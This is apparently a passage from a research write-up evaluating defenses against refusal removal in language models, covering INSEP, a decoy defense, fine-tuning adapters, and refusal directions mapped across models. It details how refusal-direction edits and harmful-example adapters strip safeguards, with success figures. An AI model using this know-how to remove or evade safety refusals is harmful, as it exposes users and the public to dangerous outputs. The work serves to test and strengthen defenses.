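The gains depend on how closely the attack resembles the one used in training. Brugere and colleagues trained on activations at the last token of the prompt. When an attacker could also search the four tokens before it, the worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.33, compared with about 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered it to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test a fitted edit like Young's, which needs no estimate of a direction. Young recommends such a test for every defense built around the refusal direction.

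INSEP does not protect against adapters trained on harmful examples. After a brief fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.2-1B, the harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it, and none of the other defenses differed from the undefended model by more than 0.07. Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main evaluation and treat it as a separate threat. But it matters to developers concerned with refusal-removing adapters, because training on harmful examples is a common way to make them.

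### Changes carried over from the previous release

In all of these tests, the attacker tries to remove refusals by working on the hardened model itself. *INSEP* estimates the directions for its direction edits from the defended model, and Labunets did the same with each trained copy. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a decoy defense that makes a model give false answers to dangerous questions once its refusals are removed. The paper tests the defense on three sizes of Qwen3.5 and on Qwen3.8-27B, a successor released after the method was final. But it rebuilds the attack for each model, so it never tries a change made for Qwen3.5 on the successor.

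An old adapter could get around a defense like INSEP, because the defense corrupts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction and the adapter contains an estimate from before the defense existed. However, Brugere and colleagues report that in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the squared distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts fell from 5.06 to 0.05, so the distance itself fell from about 2.25 to 0.22. No direction can separate two averages by more than the distance between them, so the old refusal direction separates them by at most 0.22 in the defended model, and simply erasing it there would remove little.

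By contrast, an adapter that stores an old direction edit subtracts what the old model's matrices wrote along that direction, regardless of what the new ones write. In this layer it would subtract roughly 2.25 where at most 0.22 remains, so harmful prompts would end up about 2 units past the harmless ones. The model might ignore this because its refusals now rely on other signals, or it might write nonsense. A low value along the old direction might also still lead later layers to produce compliance, in which case the old adapter would work better than any fresh direction edit. The figures come from one layer of one small model, and no published experiment shows which outcome occurs.

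Training a newer release to open its refusals in varied ways would probably make it more resistant to an old adapter, because an adapter that removes one direction would leave any new ones the training had added. But if the release inherited most of its refusal behavior from the old weights, as the later OLMo-2 1B checkpoints seem to have done, the new directions might account for only a small part of that behavior.

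The nearest evidence that a refusal direction taken from one model can work in another comes from unhardened models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* mapped a refusal direction between models with different architectures. Erasing the mapped direction raised the share of unsafe answers about as much as erasing the target model's own direction did, for three pairs of models and mapping either way. When the direction was mapped from a Mamba model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, to a Mistral model, the share reached 60%, compared with 27% for a random control. Between 77% and 100% of the answers were coherent. A defense that only makes the direction hard to find in the new model may therefore not stop someone who maps it from another model.

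The developer is well placed to run the missing test because it has the checkpoint from just before the hardening. Adapters made for that checkpoint match the hardened model more closely than adapters from earlier releases do, so they should be the hardest for it to resist. If they fail to remove refusals, older adapters will probably fail too, but if they succeed, the hardening has stopped only people who make their adapters from the new model. The test should include a trained adapter as well as a stored direction edit. If the unhardened checkpoint, or one close to it, is already public, anyone could remove its refusals and ignore the hardened version.
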